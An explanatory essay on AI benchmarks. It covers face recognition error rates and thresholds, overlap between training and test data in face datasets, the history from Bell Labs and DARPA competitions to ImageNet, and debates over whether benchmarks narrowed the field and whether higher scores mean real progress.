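# Benchmarks as Measures of Progress in AI, and the Ethics of Face Datasets

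## What is a benchmark, and how is a face recognition system scored?

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a shared test that researchers use to score and compare AI systems, including systems built by separate groups with different methods. The practice grew out of how US government funders judged research in the 1980s, and much of the field now uses benchmarks to measure its progress. Face recognition benchmarks are made from photographs of real people, which raises ethical questions that a collection of handwritten digits does not.

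*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts. The learning problem specifies what the system has to predict. The dataset consists of a training set, from which a model learns, and a test set, on which it is scored. The metric is the rule that turns the model's answers into a score, and the leaderboard publicly ranks models by their scores.

One example of a benchmark is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The learning problem is to identify the digit, from 0 to 9, in each image. Researchers train a model on labeled images, then test it on new ones. The metric is accuracy, the share of test images the model labels correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 digits, and researchers regard MNIST as solved.

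A score on 10,000 particular digits is of little interest for its own sake. People want to know the expected error, meaning the average error over all the digits the model could ever meet. Nobody can observe that, so researchers compute the empirical error, the average over the test set:

empirical error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of test images, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer for image i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch (for MNIST, 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong). Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together allow the empirical error to be used as an estimate of the expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, the test items must be drawn independently and at random from the same population, and there must be enough of them for chance variation to average out.

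Researchers keep the test set out of training so that it remains independent. A large model can memorise its training images and their labels, and its score on those images would then be a poor guide to how well it recognises new digits.

### Training sets and test sets of faces

Face datasets are used for both training and testing. MS-Celeb-1M, with about 10 million images of 100,000 celebrities, is a training set, and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), with 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, is the classic test set. The two uses often overlap. Raji and Fried (2021) surveyed more than 100 face datasets in *About Face* and found that LFW, the first to draw its photographs from the web, inspired more scraped collections for both training and benchmarking. They count CASIA-WebFace, a set of half a million images, among the popular benchmarks of its time, while *Contamination at the Operating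 Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a training set. Researchers have also used VGGFace2, another training set, for testing.

Two face datasets can contain the same people because their builders collected pictures of the same celebrities from the web. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, compared the test set LFW with the training set MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. For each of 12,000 test images, software picked the two most similar training images, and human annotators judged whether each of the 24,000 pairs showed the same person. They found that 2,009 of the people in the test set, or 46.93%, were also in the training set.

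People chosen for a test set because they are absent from existing face datasets can still turn up in later ones. The builders of IJB-C, a test set of 3,531 people made for a US intelligence research agency, chose people who did not appear in the popular face datasets of the day. Researchers later scraped a much larger training set, WebFace42M, and Dai and colleagues flagged 14.3% of IJB-C's subjects as present in it. They checked 100 flagged cases by eye, and the results suggest that the true figure is nearer 10%.

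The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known independent tests of face recognition, avoids the problem by keeping its test photographs private. Developers submit finished software and NIST runs it. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, add that this resembles real use, since a developer very often has no access to a customer's images.

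### From a face to a decision

Software that processes faces does one or more of four tasks, which Raji and Fried define as follows:

- Face detection locates a face within an image.
- Face verification, or 1:1 matching, compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, as when a phone checks its owner's face.
- Face identification, or 1:N matching, searches a gallery of N faces for the person in a photograph.
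- Facial analysis sorts a face into categories such as age, gender or expression.

Face analysis differs from verification and identification because it describes a face without determining whose it is. It is a classification problem like MNIST, and researchers usually score it by accuracy. The other two tasks both rely on measuring how similar two faces are.

*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) describes face recognition in two phases. In the first, enrolment, the system reduces the face in a reference photograph, such as a passport portrait, to a list of numbers called a template or embedding, and stores it. In current systems a neural network produces this list, having learned from its training set to give similar lists to photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists to photographs of different people. In the second phase, recognition, the system makes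 a list from a new photograph and compares it with the stored one to get a similarity score. A common choice of score is cosine similarity, which is calculated by scaling both lists to length 1, multiplying them number by number, and adding up the products. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher score means the system rates the faces as more alike.

The system then needs a threshold, a score at or above which it declares a match. Thresholds do not carry over from one product to another, because a raw score means little until someone has worked out how often pairs of different people reach it. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides by Patrick Grother, who works on these tests at NIST, shows how several algorithms scored two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave the pair 0.4118, a strong match, because fewer than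 one in a million pairs of different people would score that high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave it 0.562 and failed, because about 2 in every 1,000 pairs of different people reached that score. An algorithm from a third company, Idemia, uses another scale and gave the pair 6803.72.

### Two error rates and one threshold

A verification system can go wrong in two ways. It can accept two different people as one person, and it can reject two photographs of the same person. Each mistake has its own rate, measured over its own set of comparisons:

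- The false match rate (FMR) is the number of wrongly accepted pairs divided by the number of all pairs that show different people.
- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the number of wrongly rejected pairs divided by the number of all pairs that show one person.

Both rates depend on the threshold. Pairs of images of the same person mostly score high and pairs of strangers mostly score low, but the two groups overlap because people age and turn their heads, and some strangers look alike. Raising the threshold rejects more pairs of strangers but also more genuine pairs, so FMR falls and FNMR rises. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the groups separate completely. The system's owner chooses the threshold, and the right balance for a bank may differ from the right balance for a photo album.

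The figures below show the trade-off for one published model on IJB-C, with a different threshold in each row.

| FMR (strangers accepted) | FNMR (same person rejected) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.61% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.32% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.61% |

These miss rates are 100% minus the hit rates that Dai and colleagues reprint, and the last row may be unreliable. IJB-C's official protocol has 15.6 million comparisons of different people, but the same 3,531 people recur throughout, and a person with a commonplace face will produce several false matches. Dai and colleagues estimate that the comparisons carry as much information as 2.7 million independent ones. At a false match rate of one in a million, that gives about three independent false matches. Two common rules of thumb call for at least ten and at least thirty.

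An accuracy figure therefore means little without the threshold used to measure it. Researchers usually fix the FMR at a target and report the resulting FNMR, and they call this pair an operating point. Otherwise, changing the threshold can make the results look better. Raji and Fried recount that when researchers published poor results for Amazon's face recognition product on some groups of people, Amazon re-tested it at a higher threshold and claimed better performance, though its police clients were using the much lower default.

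LFW is too small to test systems at strict operating points. Its protocol has 6,000 pairs of images, half showing the same person and half showing different people, and a system's score is the share of pairs it classifies correctly. Because only 3,000 pairs show different people, a single false match gives an FMR of 1 in 3,000. When Wu and colleagues retrained six leading methods under identical conditions, all scored between 99.75% and 99.83% on LFW.

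The choice of operating point also affects how harmful a leak between training and test data appears. Wu and colleagues trained the six methods with and without the people who appear in LFW, dropping the same number of identity folders each time. With the overlapping people included and their mislabelled folders merged, average accuracy on LFW and two harder variants rose by 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points, which seems negligible. Dai and colleagues looked at strict thresholds instead. They tested a model trained on WebFace42M on MS1MV3, another cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. Their audit flagged 88.6% of the people in MS1MV3 as present in the training data. When they removed the flagged people and some duplicate entries from the test, without changing the model, the FNMR at an FMR of one in a million rose from 1.38% to 19.14%.

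Most of the growth in this gap at strict settings comes from the threshold. The model had learned to keep the people in its training set apart, so photos of two different people from that set almost never scored high. The few highest-scoring pairs of different people determine a strict threshold, so it fell at 0.34, compared with 0.53 for unfamiliar people. Genuine pairs easily cleared the lower threshold. Removing the same number of people at random made no difference, so the size of the test does not explain the result. However, the people outside the training set may also have been harder to recognise for other reasons. Because they were missing from an enormous collection of celebrities, they may be more obscure, with fewer or worse photographs, which could account for some of the fourteenfold gap.

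### Searching a gallery

In identification, unlike verification, the person in the photograph may not be in the gallery. Grother describes two ways of running a search. In an investigation, the system has no effective threshold and returns a fixed number of candidates, say the eight highest scores, for a human to review. Every search for an absent person produces wrong candidates, so the algorithm's false alarm rate is 100% and catching the errors depends on the reviewer. In "lights out" identification, the system returns only candidates that score above a threshold, often without human review, and most searches for absent people should return nothing.

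How often do they return someone? Suppose the system simply compares the photograph with each of the N gallery faces in turn, and that each comparison is independent and has the same FMR. A comparison with a stranger correctly fails to match with probability 1 − FMR. All N of them do so with probability (1 − FMR)^N. The chance of at least one false match is what remains:

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running set of results on how error rates vary between groups of people, sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate (FMR) of 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000, when it compares false matches. That is a small risk in a single verification, but it grows with the size of the gallery in a search. With a gallery of 10,000 people, the chance of no false match is 0.99997^10,000, or about 0.74, so about 26% of searches for someone who is not in the gallery will return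 at least one wrong person. The figure is 3% with 1,000 people and 95% with 100,000.

Large galleries therefore need far stricter thresholds. Grother and colleagues calculated that, for a gallery of 12 million mugshots, limiting false alarms to 1 search in 400 requires an FMR of roughly 1 in 5 billion. As in verification, stricter thresholds cause more misses. With no threshold, the best algorithms of early 2021 failed to rank the right person first in close to 0.1% of searches of that gallery. When the threshold allowed only one false alarm per 1,000 searches, the two best missed between 3% and 5% of the people who were in the gallery.

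The formula is a simplification, and its result can be too high or too low. It uses one FMR for everybody, although the rate differs between groups of people, so a gallery full of people who resemble the person searched for will produce more false alarms than the average rate implies. It also assumes that a search consists of N separate comparisons. NIST warns that an important subset of search algorithms do not work this way, and that some adjust the scores of strangers to keep the false alarm rate constant as the gallery grows. The formula does not apply to these algorithms, and running real searches and counting the errors is the only way to measure their error rates.

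## How did benchmark scores come to stand for progress in AI?

In the late 1950s several US laboratories were developing ways for computers to read handwritten characters. Each tested its method on its own samples, so nobody could tell which was best. At Bell Labs, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky built a scanner to make a comparison possible. They asked 50 people to write the 26 capital letters and the ten digits, and the scanner recorded each of the 1,800 characters on punch cards as a 12-by-12 grid of black or white cells.

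Highleyman and Kamentsky then tested other people's methods on their own set of characters. Woody Bledsoe and a colleague had reported reading 78.4% of hand-printed characters correctly, but when the Bell Labs pair copied the method and ran it on their data, it read 19.6% correctly, as Orr and Kang (2024) recount in *AI as a Sport*. Bledsoe asked for the data, and Highleyman mailed him the cards. Bledsoe adjusted his method on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other ten, probably the first documented split between a training set and a test set. He got about 40% right, according to the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

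None of this proves that Bledsoe's original figure was wrong. The Bell Labs characters came from different writers, and Bledsoe thought there were too few of them and suggested that good results might take 1,000 alphabets. But other researchers could now work on the same problem. Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation used Bledsoe's split and read 58.3% of the characters correctly, and a team at the Stanford Research Institute later reached 68.3%. Human readers managed 84.3% in an informal trial, which gave researchers an idea of how far the machines had to go.

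Highleyman offered copies of his dataset to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage. He warned that it was an incomplete, temporary standard and that a formal one would need more thought. Fewer than twenty copies may have gone out. He left the field by 1963, and few researchers remembered his dataset when benchmarks became popular in the late 1980s. By then, the pressure for a shared test came from research funders.

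### How a funder came to ask for scores

Early AI researchers in the United States had generous funding and little oversight, according to Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), which draws on 45 interviews, archives and publication records. Their main funder, the US military's research agency DARPA (then called ARPA), gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $2.2 million in 1963. For about three decades, it made large annual grants to a few leading groups with few conditions. The researchers promised a great deal. Freiesleben and Zezulka recall that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT asked a group of students to build a significant part of an artificial visual system in one summer.

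Language research lost its funders' trust first. John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive, wrote a pessimistic report on machine translation in 1966. In 1969 he published a letter that likened speech recognition to schemes for turning water into gasoline, and said its promoters sold it with glamour and deceit. Funding for computational linguistics largely stopped until the mid-1980s. Companies meanwhile invested heavily in expert systems, programs that reason from if-then rules written by hand, but that boom collapsed in the late 1980s.

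DARPA's managers had struggled to tell which projects were working. According to a history that the agency commissioned, cited by Koch and Peterson, managers lacked the technical knowledge to judge the work, and grant holders had an understanding that they would not embarrass one another. So the managers watched for nervous speakers and bored audiences. Researchers had trouble judging their own work too. According to the report of the *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems*, held in December 1988, groups that did test their language systems often compared a system only with its earlier version.

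Koch and Peterson trace the remedy to Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, who proposed a competition in 1985. Charles Wayne, who had just come from the National Security Agency, turned the idea into a programme. Other histories start with Wayne, and *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) also stresses the role of Fred Jelinek, who was promoting the same approach at IBM.

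Under the common task framework, DARPA chose a narrow task and a way of scoring it, such as the share of words a program transcribes correctly from a recording. Teams built their systems from shared data, and NIST, a neutral party, scored them on recordings the teams had not used. The winner got the grant, but every team had to explain its methods to the others.

In the first competition, in 1987, Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on hand-written rules. BBN Technologies, a research company, entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that estimates from recorded speech which sequences of sounds and words are most likely. Such models had existed since the 1960s, and linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". BBN's system won by a small margin, to everyone's surprise. Five more teams joined the following year, and BBN's system won decisively.

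Wayne also had NIST curate data that researchers could keep and reuse. A prototype of the best-known collection, TIMIT, came out on CD-ROM in December 1988. It had 630 speakers who each read ten sentences, and it was already divided into training and test portions. Most of the speakers worked at Texas Instruments, 70% were men, and the documentation lists 578 of the 630 as White. A system's score on TIMIT was therefore weak evidence of how well it would recognize the speech of people unlike these speakers.

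Some officials objected that no amount of measurement would make an impossible task possible. Researchers disliked losing the freedom to choose their own problems, and one compared the regime to "being in first grade again". The measure was also crude, because it ignored how much each word mattered to the meaning of the sentence.

Researchers who had objected to two official tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour, because an immediate score showed them whether a change had helped. Some laboratories joined the evaluations without any DARPA money. A falling error rate also made sense to officials who did not understand the technical work. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, calls the emphasis on evaluation "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and argues that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic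 language and information processing*, reports the claim that the DARPA evaluations had greatly improved performance, but adds that these laboratory tests relied on very strong assumptions.

The growth of the field gave researchers a second reason to rely on scores. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered a community so small that everybody knew everybody and a good demonstration was enough to impress colleagues. It grew too large for that in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Some thought researchers had come to use benchmarks instead to keep track of who had achieved what.

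### From government tests to public contests

Researchers outside the DARPA programme were also building shared tests. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to compare his learning methods with decision trees, a rival family of methods. He put a collection of datasets online, and it grew into the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Other researchers adopted it quickly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier findings. At the main machine learning conference in 1995, Lorenza Saitta protested that the repository let researchers publish dull papers, each reporting a small gain from a small change to an existing method. People still make the same complaint about benchmarks.

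MNIST, the set of handwritten digits described earlier, added a public ranking. Yann LeCun, one of its creators, kept a list of results on his personal website. In February 1999 the error rates ran from 12.0% for the simplest method to 0.7% for a neural network, a model made of layers of simple units whose connections change during training. A support vector machine, which sorts examples by finding the widest gap between two categories, was just behind at 0.8%, so no family of methods had a large lead.

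Koch and Peterson write that over these years a top score on a recognised benchmark replaced theoretical novelty as the requirement for publication at a major machine learning conference. A top score did not guarantee acceptance, but a paper without one had little chance. From then on, researchers had to achieve a higher score to show progress. The method also spread to other problems. From 1992, DARPA and NIST ran yearly evaluations of text search, and another US government programme, FERET, tested face recognition in a similar way.

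Companies then took up the format. In October 2006 Netflix, which still rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone whose software could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It released about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers and withheld others for scoring. About 40,000 teams formed, 5,169 of them sent in entries, and a public leaderboard showed how close each was to the target. In June 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached the target.

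Netflix paid the prize but never used the winning system. Orr and Kang give two reasons. The winner had combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix's engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running them. The company had also started streaming films in 2007, so it could now see what people watched, paused and abandoned, and predicting that had become more useful than predicting how many stars they would give a DVD. The leaderboard had measured progress on the task Netflix set in 2006, but that task had lost much of its value to the company by the time a team won.

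### ImageNet and the 2012 result

ImageNet began as a very large collection of labelled photographs. Its makers took nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each one. Over several years, they paid about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries to check whether the pictures matched the words. The yearly competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, used a smaller portion of about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories. The categories included 118 breeds of dog but only three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). Researchers at the time wanted a test with many categories that were hard to tell apart.

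In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points lower than any competitor's. Its design was close to one LeCun had published in 1989, but it had about 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 10,000 in LeCun's. Krizhevsky and his colleagues could train a network of that size because ImageNet supplied enough labelled pictures and because they ran it on graphics cards, chips made for video games that do many calculations at once.

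Neural networks had been out of favour, partly because they were slow and awkward to train. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio later described AlexNet as the catalyst of the revolution in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The three were leading advocates of deep learning, but historians of the field also date the change to AlexNet. Most researchers concluded that bigger networks and datasets produce better scores, and they acted on that conclusion for the next decade.

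### Which benchmarks did researchers use?

By 2020 machine learning had thousands of datasets. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues asked how many of them researchers relied on. They took their data from Papers With Code, a website where volunteers and software recorded which papers used which datasets and for what task. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers, 2,063 datasets and 133 tasks.

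For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If a task has n datasets, dataset i appears xᵢ times, and the average number of uses is x̄, then:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² x̄)

The sum adds the differences in use between every pair of datasets. Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The corrected figure is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they use only one. For a task with four datasets, one used seven times and the others once each, the differences add up to 36 and the denominator is 80, which gives 0.45, or 0.60 after the correction.

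In 2020 the median coefficient across tasks was also 0.60. Holding the size and age of the task constant, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, although the rise was weaker in language research. They also found that in the median task, 57.8% of dataset uses involved data made for a different task. In computer vision the share was 71.9%. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images tested their systems on data made for that purpose. Across the collection, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

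Face recognition was among the tasks they looked at more closely. Four of its eight leading datasets, accounting for about a third of all uses, had been paid for entirely by companies, the US military or the Chinese government. The four include the training sets MS-Celeb-1M, CASIA-WebFace and VGGFace2.

Koch and colleagues note that some concentration is useful, because researchers can compare results only if they use the same test, and because some data is too expensive for most groups to collect. They also acknowledge that the website's coverage was imperfect and that its list of tasks was partly a matter of opinion.

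No later count repeats their method across the whole field, and the counts that exist have found different patterns. Concentration persists in research on recommender systems, the kind of software Netflix wanted to improve. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) found that 517 papers used 270 datasets, a few of them heavily and many only rarely. Research on models of satellite imagery is more scattered. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) covers 152 papers that used 401 benchmarks between them. The three most popular made up only 10.6% of all evaluations, and 35% of the papers used none of the ten most popular. The Gini coefficient was still 0.51, not far below the 0.60 that Koch and colleagues found. The coefficient measures how unevenly researchers use benchmarks, not whether they have any in common, so it would be 0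 for four datasets used equally and also for 400.

The companies that build the best-known AI systems now choose which scores the public sees. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the 231 benchmarks that 11 large developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. Readers of the announcements will therefore often find no common score for comparing two companies' models.

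Benchmark production remains concentrated, even though benchmark use has become more dispersed. In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) found that three countries produced 83% of the public language model benchmarks they studied. They used a language model to infer where each author worked, so the exact share is uncertain.

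### Did benchmarking narrow the field?

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking helped turn AI research into what they call an epistemic monoculture, a field that pursues one approach, building ever larger neural networks, and judges it by one standard, accuracy.

One account begins in the 1980s, when researchers agreed to judge their work by accuracy. For about 25 years this did not reduce the variety of methods. Computers were slow and data was scarce, so several families of methods could compete for the top score. Journals and reviewers also valued other qualities, such as sound theory and the ability to learn from few examples. After graphics cards and ImageNet arrived, neural networks kept improving as researchers added data and computing power, while rival methods could not make the same use of either. Researchers needed top scores to publish, so their safest course was to start from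 the best existing network and improve it slightly.

Heavy spending followed, and in 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. Koch and Peterson describe academic research as increasingly dependent on companies for data and computing. They also say the field accepted several drawbacks in return for accuracy. Large networks are hard to explain and use a lot of electricity, and their training datasets often contain personal data that companies gathered by tracking users or scraping the web.

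*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a newer version of the argument, adds a feedback loop. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which large networks are best at. Because it is hard to see how these networks reach their answers, reviewers have less to judge them by besides the score, so benchmarks matter even more.

Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 to estimate how many used each of five approaches over time. The number on neural networks rose sharply from 2013, while the numbers on the other approaches stayed flat, so their share of a fast-growing field shrank. This timing fits their account, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that researchers switched to neural networks because they worked better. Koch and Peterson's own history partly supports that explanation, since they say the rival methods could not exploit the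 new hardware and data. Their interviews are better evidence of the pressure to avoid risky research. Several people at Apple, Google and Microsoft said that the large companies' influence had locked the field into scaling.

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, takes nearly the opposite view of what benchmarks did in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' opinions. He says deep learning carried a stigma, and it took a striking result on a test everybody understood to change people's minds. Without ImageNet, he thinks, acceptance might have come many years later or not at all. The speech competitions of 1987 and 1988 support his view. Both times, a method that the experts looked down on won in public, and the experts changed course. A field that judged work by reputation or theoretical elegance could have ignored both results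 for much longer.

Moritz Hardt takes a similar position in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts most of the criticisms, including the charge that benchmarks serve the interests of large companies. But he argues that anyone who believes AI has made real progress must also accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked, since competing for scores is the main way the field has advanced. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers reused their test sets in ways that were unsound according to statistical theory and still got useful results. Competing on benchmarks has worked in other sciences too. Freiesleben and Zezulka point to the 2024 Nobel Prize for John Jumper and Demis Hassabis, whose models for predicting the shapes of proteins had far outperformed earlier methods in a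 long-running benchmark competition.

Koch and Peterson concede much of this. They say that AI's fastest progress came after researchers gave up control over their agenda, and largely because they did. They also say it is impossible to answer whether a monoculture produces knowledge better or worse than ordinary science. Some people who once championed the method have also come to doubt it. Church wrote the tribute to Wayne, but five years later Church and Kordoni's *Emerging Trends* (2022) warned that chasing top scores squeezes out collaboration with other disciplines and could cause another collapse in funding.

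The two sides mainly disagree about what the neglected methods would have achieved with the same investment, which the publication record cannot show. Evidence from both sides suggests that the benefit Wilson describes depends on the cost of competing. In 1987 and 2012, a small team with an unfashionable method could enter the contest and win. AI researcher François Chollet told Koch and Peterson that the cost of training a leading model had since risen from about $1 million to $100 million. Supporters of a different approach may now be unable to afford an experiment that could show it works.

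## When does a higher score mean real progress?

A higher score shows that a system did better on the items in one test. People who call this progress usually expect the system to do better on other pictures too, or at the whole task, or in a railway station full of strangers. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask what else must be true for a score to support such claims. They borrow their method from psychology, which has long had the same problem with intelligence tests. An employer who hires people based on their answers to a few dozen puzzles needs a reason to think that people who do well on the puzzles are also more intelligent. Psychologists call their methods for examining such reasons validity theory.

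Freiesleben and Zezulka put the idea in a short formula:

M ∧ A → I

The claim someone wants to infer (I) seldom follows from the measured scores (M) alone, and usually requires additional assumptions (A). The same leaderboard can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. A researcher has to state the claim exactly, list its assumptions, look for evidence for and against each one, and then narrow the claim to what the evidence supports.

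The table applies four of their inferences to a face verification system that scores 99.8% on a benchmark.

| Inference | What someone claims | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It would score about 99.8% on more pairs of the same kind | The test items are independent of the system, randomly drawn and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other face benchmarks | Scores hold up across datasets, related problems and metrics |
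| Conceptualisation | It is 99.8% accurate at face verification | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task, the data covers the range of cases, and the metric reflects success |
| Decision | An airport should use it | Acting on the score serves the airport's purpose, is fair to different groups and has no harmful side effects |

Statistics can justify generalisation if the sample is random and large enough. The other claims need evidence from outside the benchmark. An airport that buys the system because of its score relies on all four claims.

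### The rebuilt ImageNet test

Even generalisation was in doubt with ImageNet. The test images should be independent of the system, but researchers spent years adjusting their networks to do well on the same images. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) cites a theoretical result that once researchers have scored many more models on a test set than it has items, a good score may no longer indicate a good model. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, even cheated on ImageNet to support its marketing, as *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* recounts.

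Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set to check whether models had overfit to the first. They collected Flickr pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. This gave them 10,000 new images that nobody had tuned a network on. They then ran more than 60 models on both sets, from methods older than AlexNet to the best networks of 2018.

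Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ImageNet competition used a more lenient measure, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five guesses. On that measure the best model dropped from 96% to 90%, which put it between the competition winners of 2013 and 2014, a loss of about five years of progress.

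Chance cannot explain a drop of this size, since a test of 10,000 images has a margin of error of about one point. Years of tuning could have caused it, but then the newest models should have lost the most, because they had profited from the most tuning. They lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues found that the results lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point a model gained on the old images therefore went with a gain of about 1.11 points on the new ones. The same experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, gave drops of 3 to 15 points and an even steeper slope of 1.69.

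The most likely remaining explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. When the team kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models almost exactly matched their original scores. The choice of which correctly labelled images to keep therefore changed the models' scores by more than ten points.

The order of the models hardly changed between the old and new images. AlexNet came 64th on both sets. The model ranked first on the old images came third on the new ones, and the fourth came first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images, so the swap means little. Freiesleben and Zezulka collect similar findings from other tests. Sixteen models trained on ImageNet kept almost the same order on other sets of pictures. Six well-known methods also produced similar gains when researchers trained them from scratch on ImageNot, a noisy web collection designed to be as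 unlike ImageNet as possible.

In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks by arguing that model rankings carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, even though accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets. On this view, benchmarks are mainly useful for ranking models, since a harder dataset can lower every model's accuracy without changing which one is best. Someone choosing between two image classifiers could rely on their ImageNet ranking to find the better one, but should not expect a model that scores 83% on ImageNet to be as accurate on their own photographs.

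Freiesleben and Zezulka largely agree, and conclude that ImageNet supports claims about rankings much better than claims about error rates. But a benchmark can rank models correctly and still exaggerate how much they have improved. When experts allowed several correct labels per image, the models stayed in roughly the same order but the gaps between them shrank. The rankings also don't show that small distortions of the pictures still caused sharp drops in accuracy.

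### When the ranking depends on the test

The models in the ImageNet studies did one task, and researchers knew what data they had been trained on. Language models do many tasks, their training data is often unknown to researchers, and their rankings are less stable.

A language benchmark often combines several tasks into one average. SuperGLUE, for example, has eight, including question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of about 55 models on each task and recalculated the ranking for each of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks. Six different models came first in at least one of these rankings. When the researchers compared the top three or the top five, almost 60 of the 70 selections gave a different list.

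Dehghani and colleagues found the same thing in two other benchmarks. In a benchmark of 19 vision tasks, the ranking on a single task had an average correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking. Kendall's correlation, which they used, is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.60 means that the rankings disagree on one pair in five. On a few tasks the correlation was negative. In the other benchmark, for models that read long texts, the overall winner did not come first on any of the five tasks that they list separately.

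*The Benchmark Lottery* argues that, to win, a method has to suit the tasks that the research community happens to have settled on. Its example is GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, where seven of the eight tasks involve judging how two pieces of text relate. This suits transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, because they can compare two texts directly. Other plausible tasks might have encouraged other designs. The study shows that the choice of tasks affects the winner, but it does not show that the field picked the wrong kind of network.

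Hardt also points out that when a multi-task benchmark ranks models by averages, adding weak models can change the order of the strong ones. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place over three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and B beats A on the third, so A's average place is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Then two weak models are added. They take the last two places on the first two tasks but land between B and A on the third, which pushes A down to fourth there. A's average becomes 2.00 and B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads even though neither A nor B has changed.

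The other difficulty is that companies train language models on huge copies of the web, which may include the test questions or something close to them. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student who crammed gets a better mark than a stronger student who did not. He proposes giving every model the same brief extra training on examples of the task before the test, so that all are equally prepared. Outside testers do not always have the access to the models that this requires.

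Face recognition has the same problem, as the overlaps between training and test sets showed earlier. If rival systems were trained on different collections of celebrities, the one whose training set includes more of the people in the test has an advantage that it will not have on people outside its training set.

### Can a benchmark measure general ability?

Computer scientists have also used benchmarks as evidence of abilities much broader than a single task. The GLUE paper presented its benchmark as a test of general language understanding. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that one of its models had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

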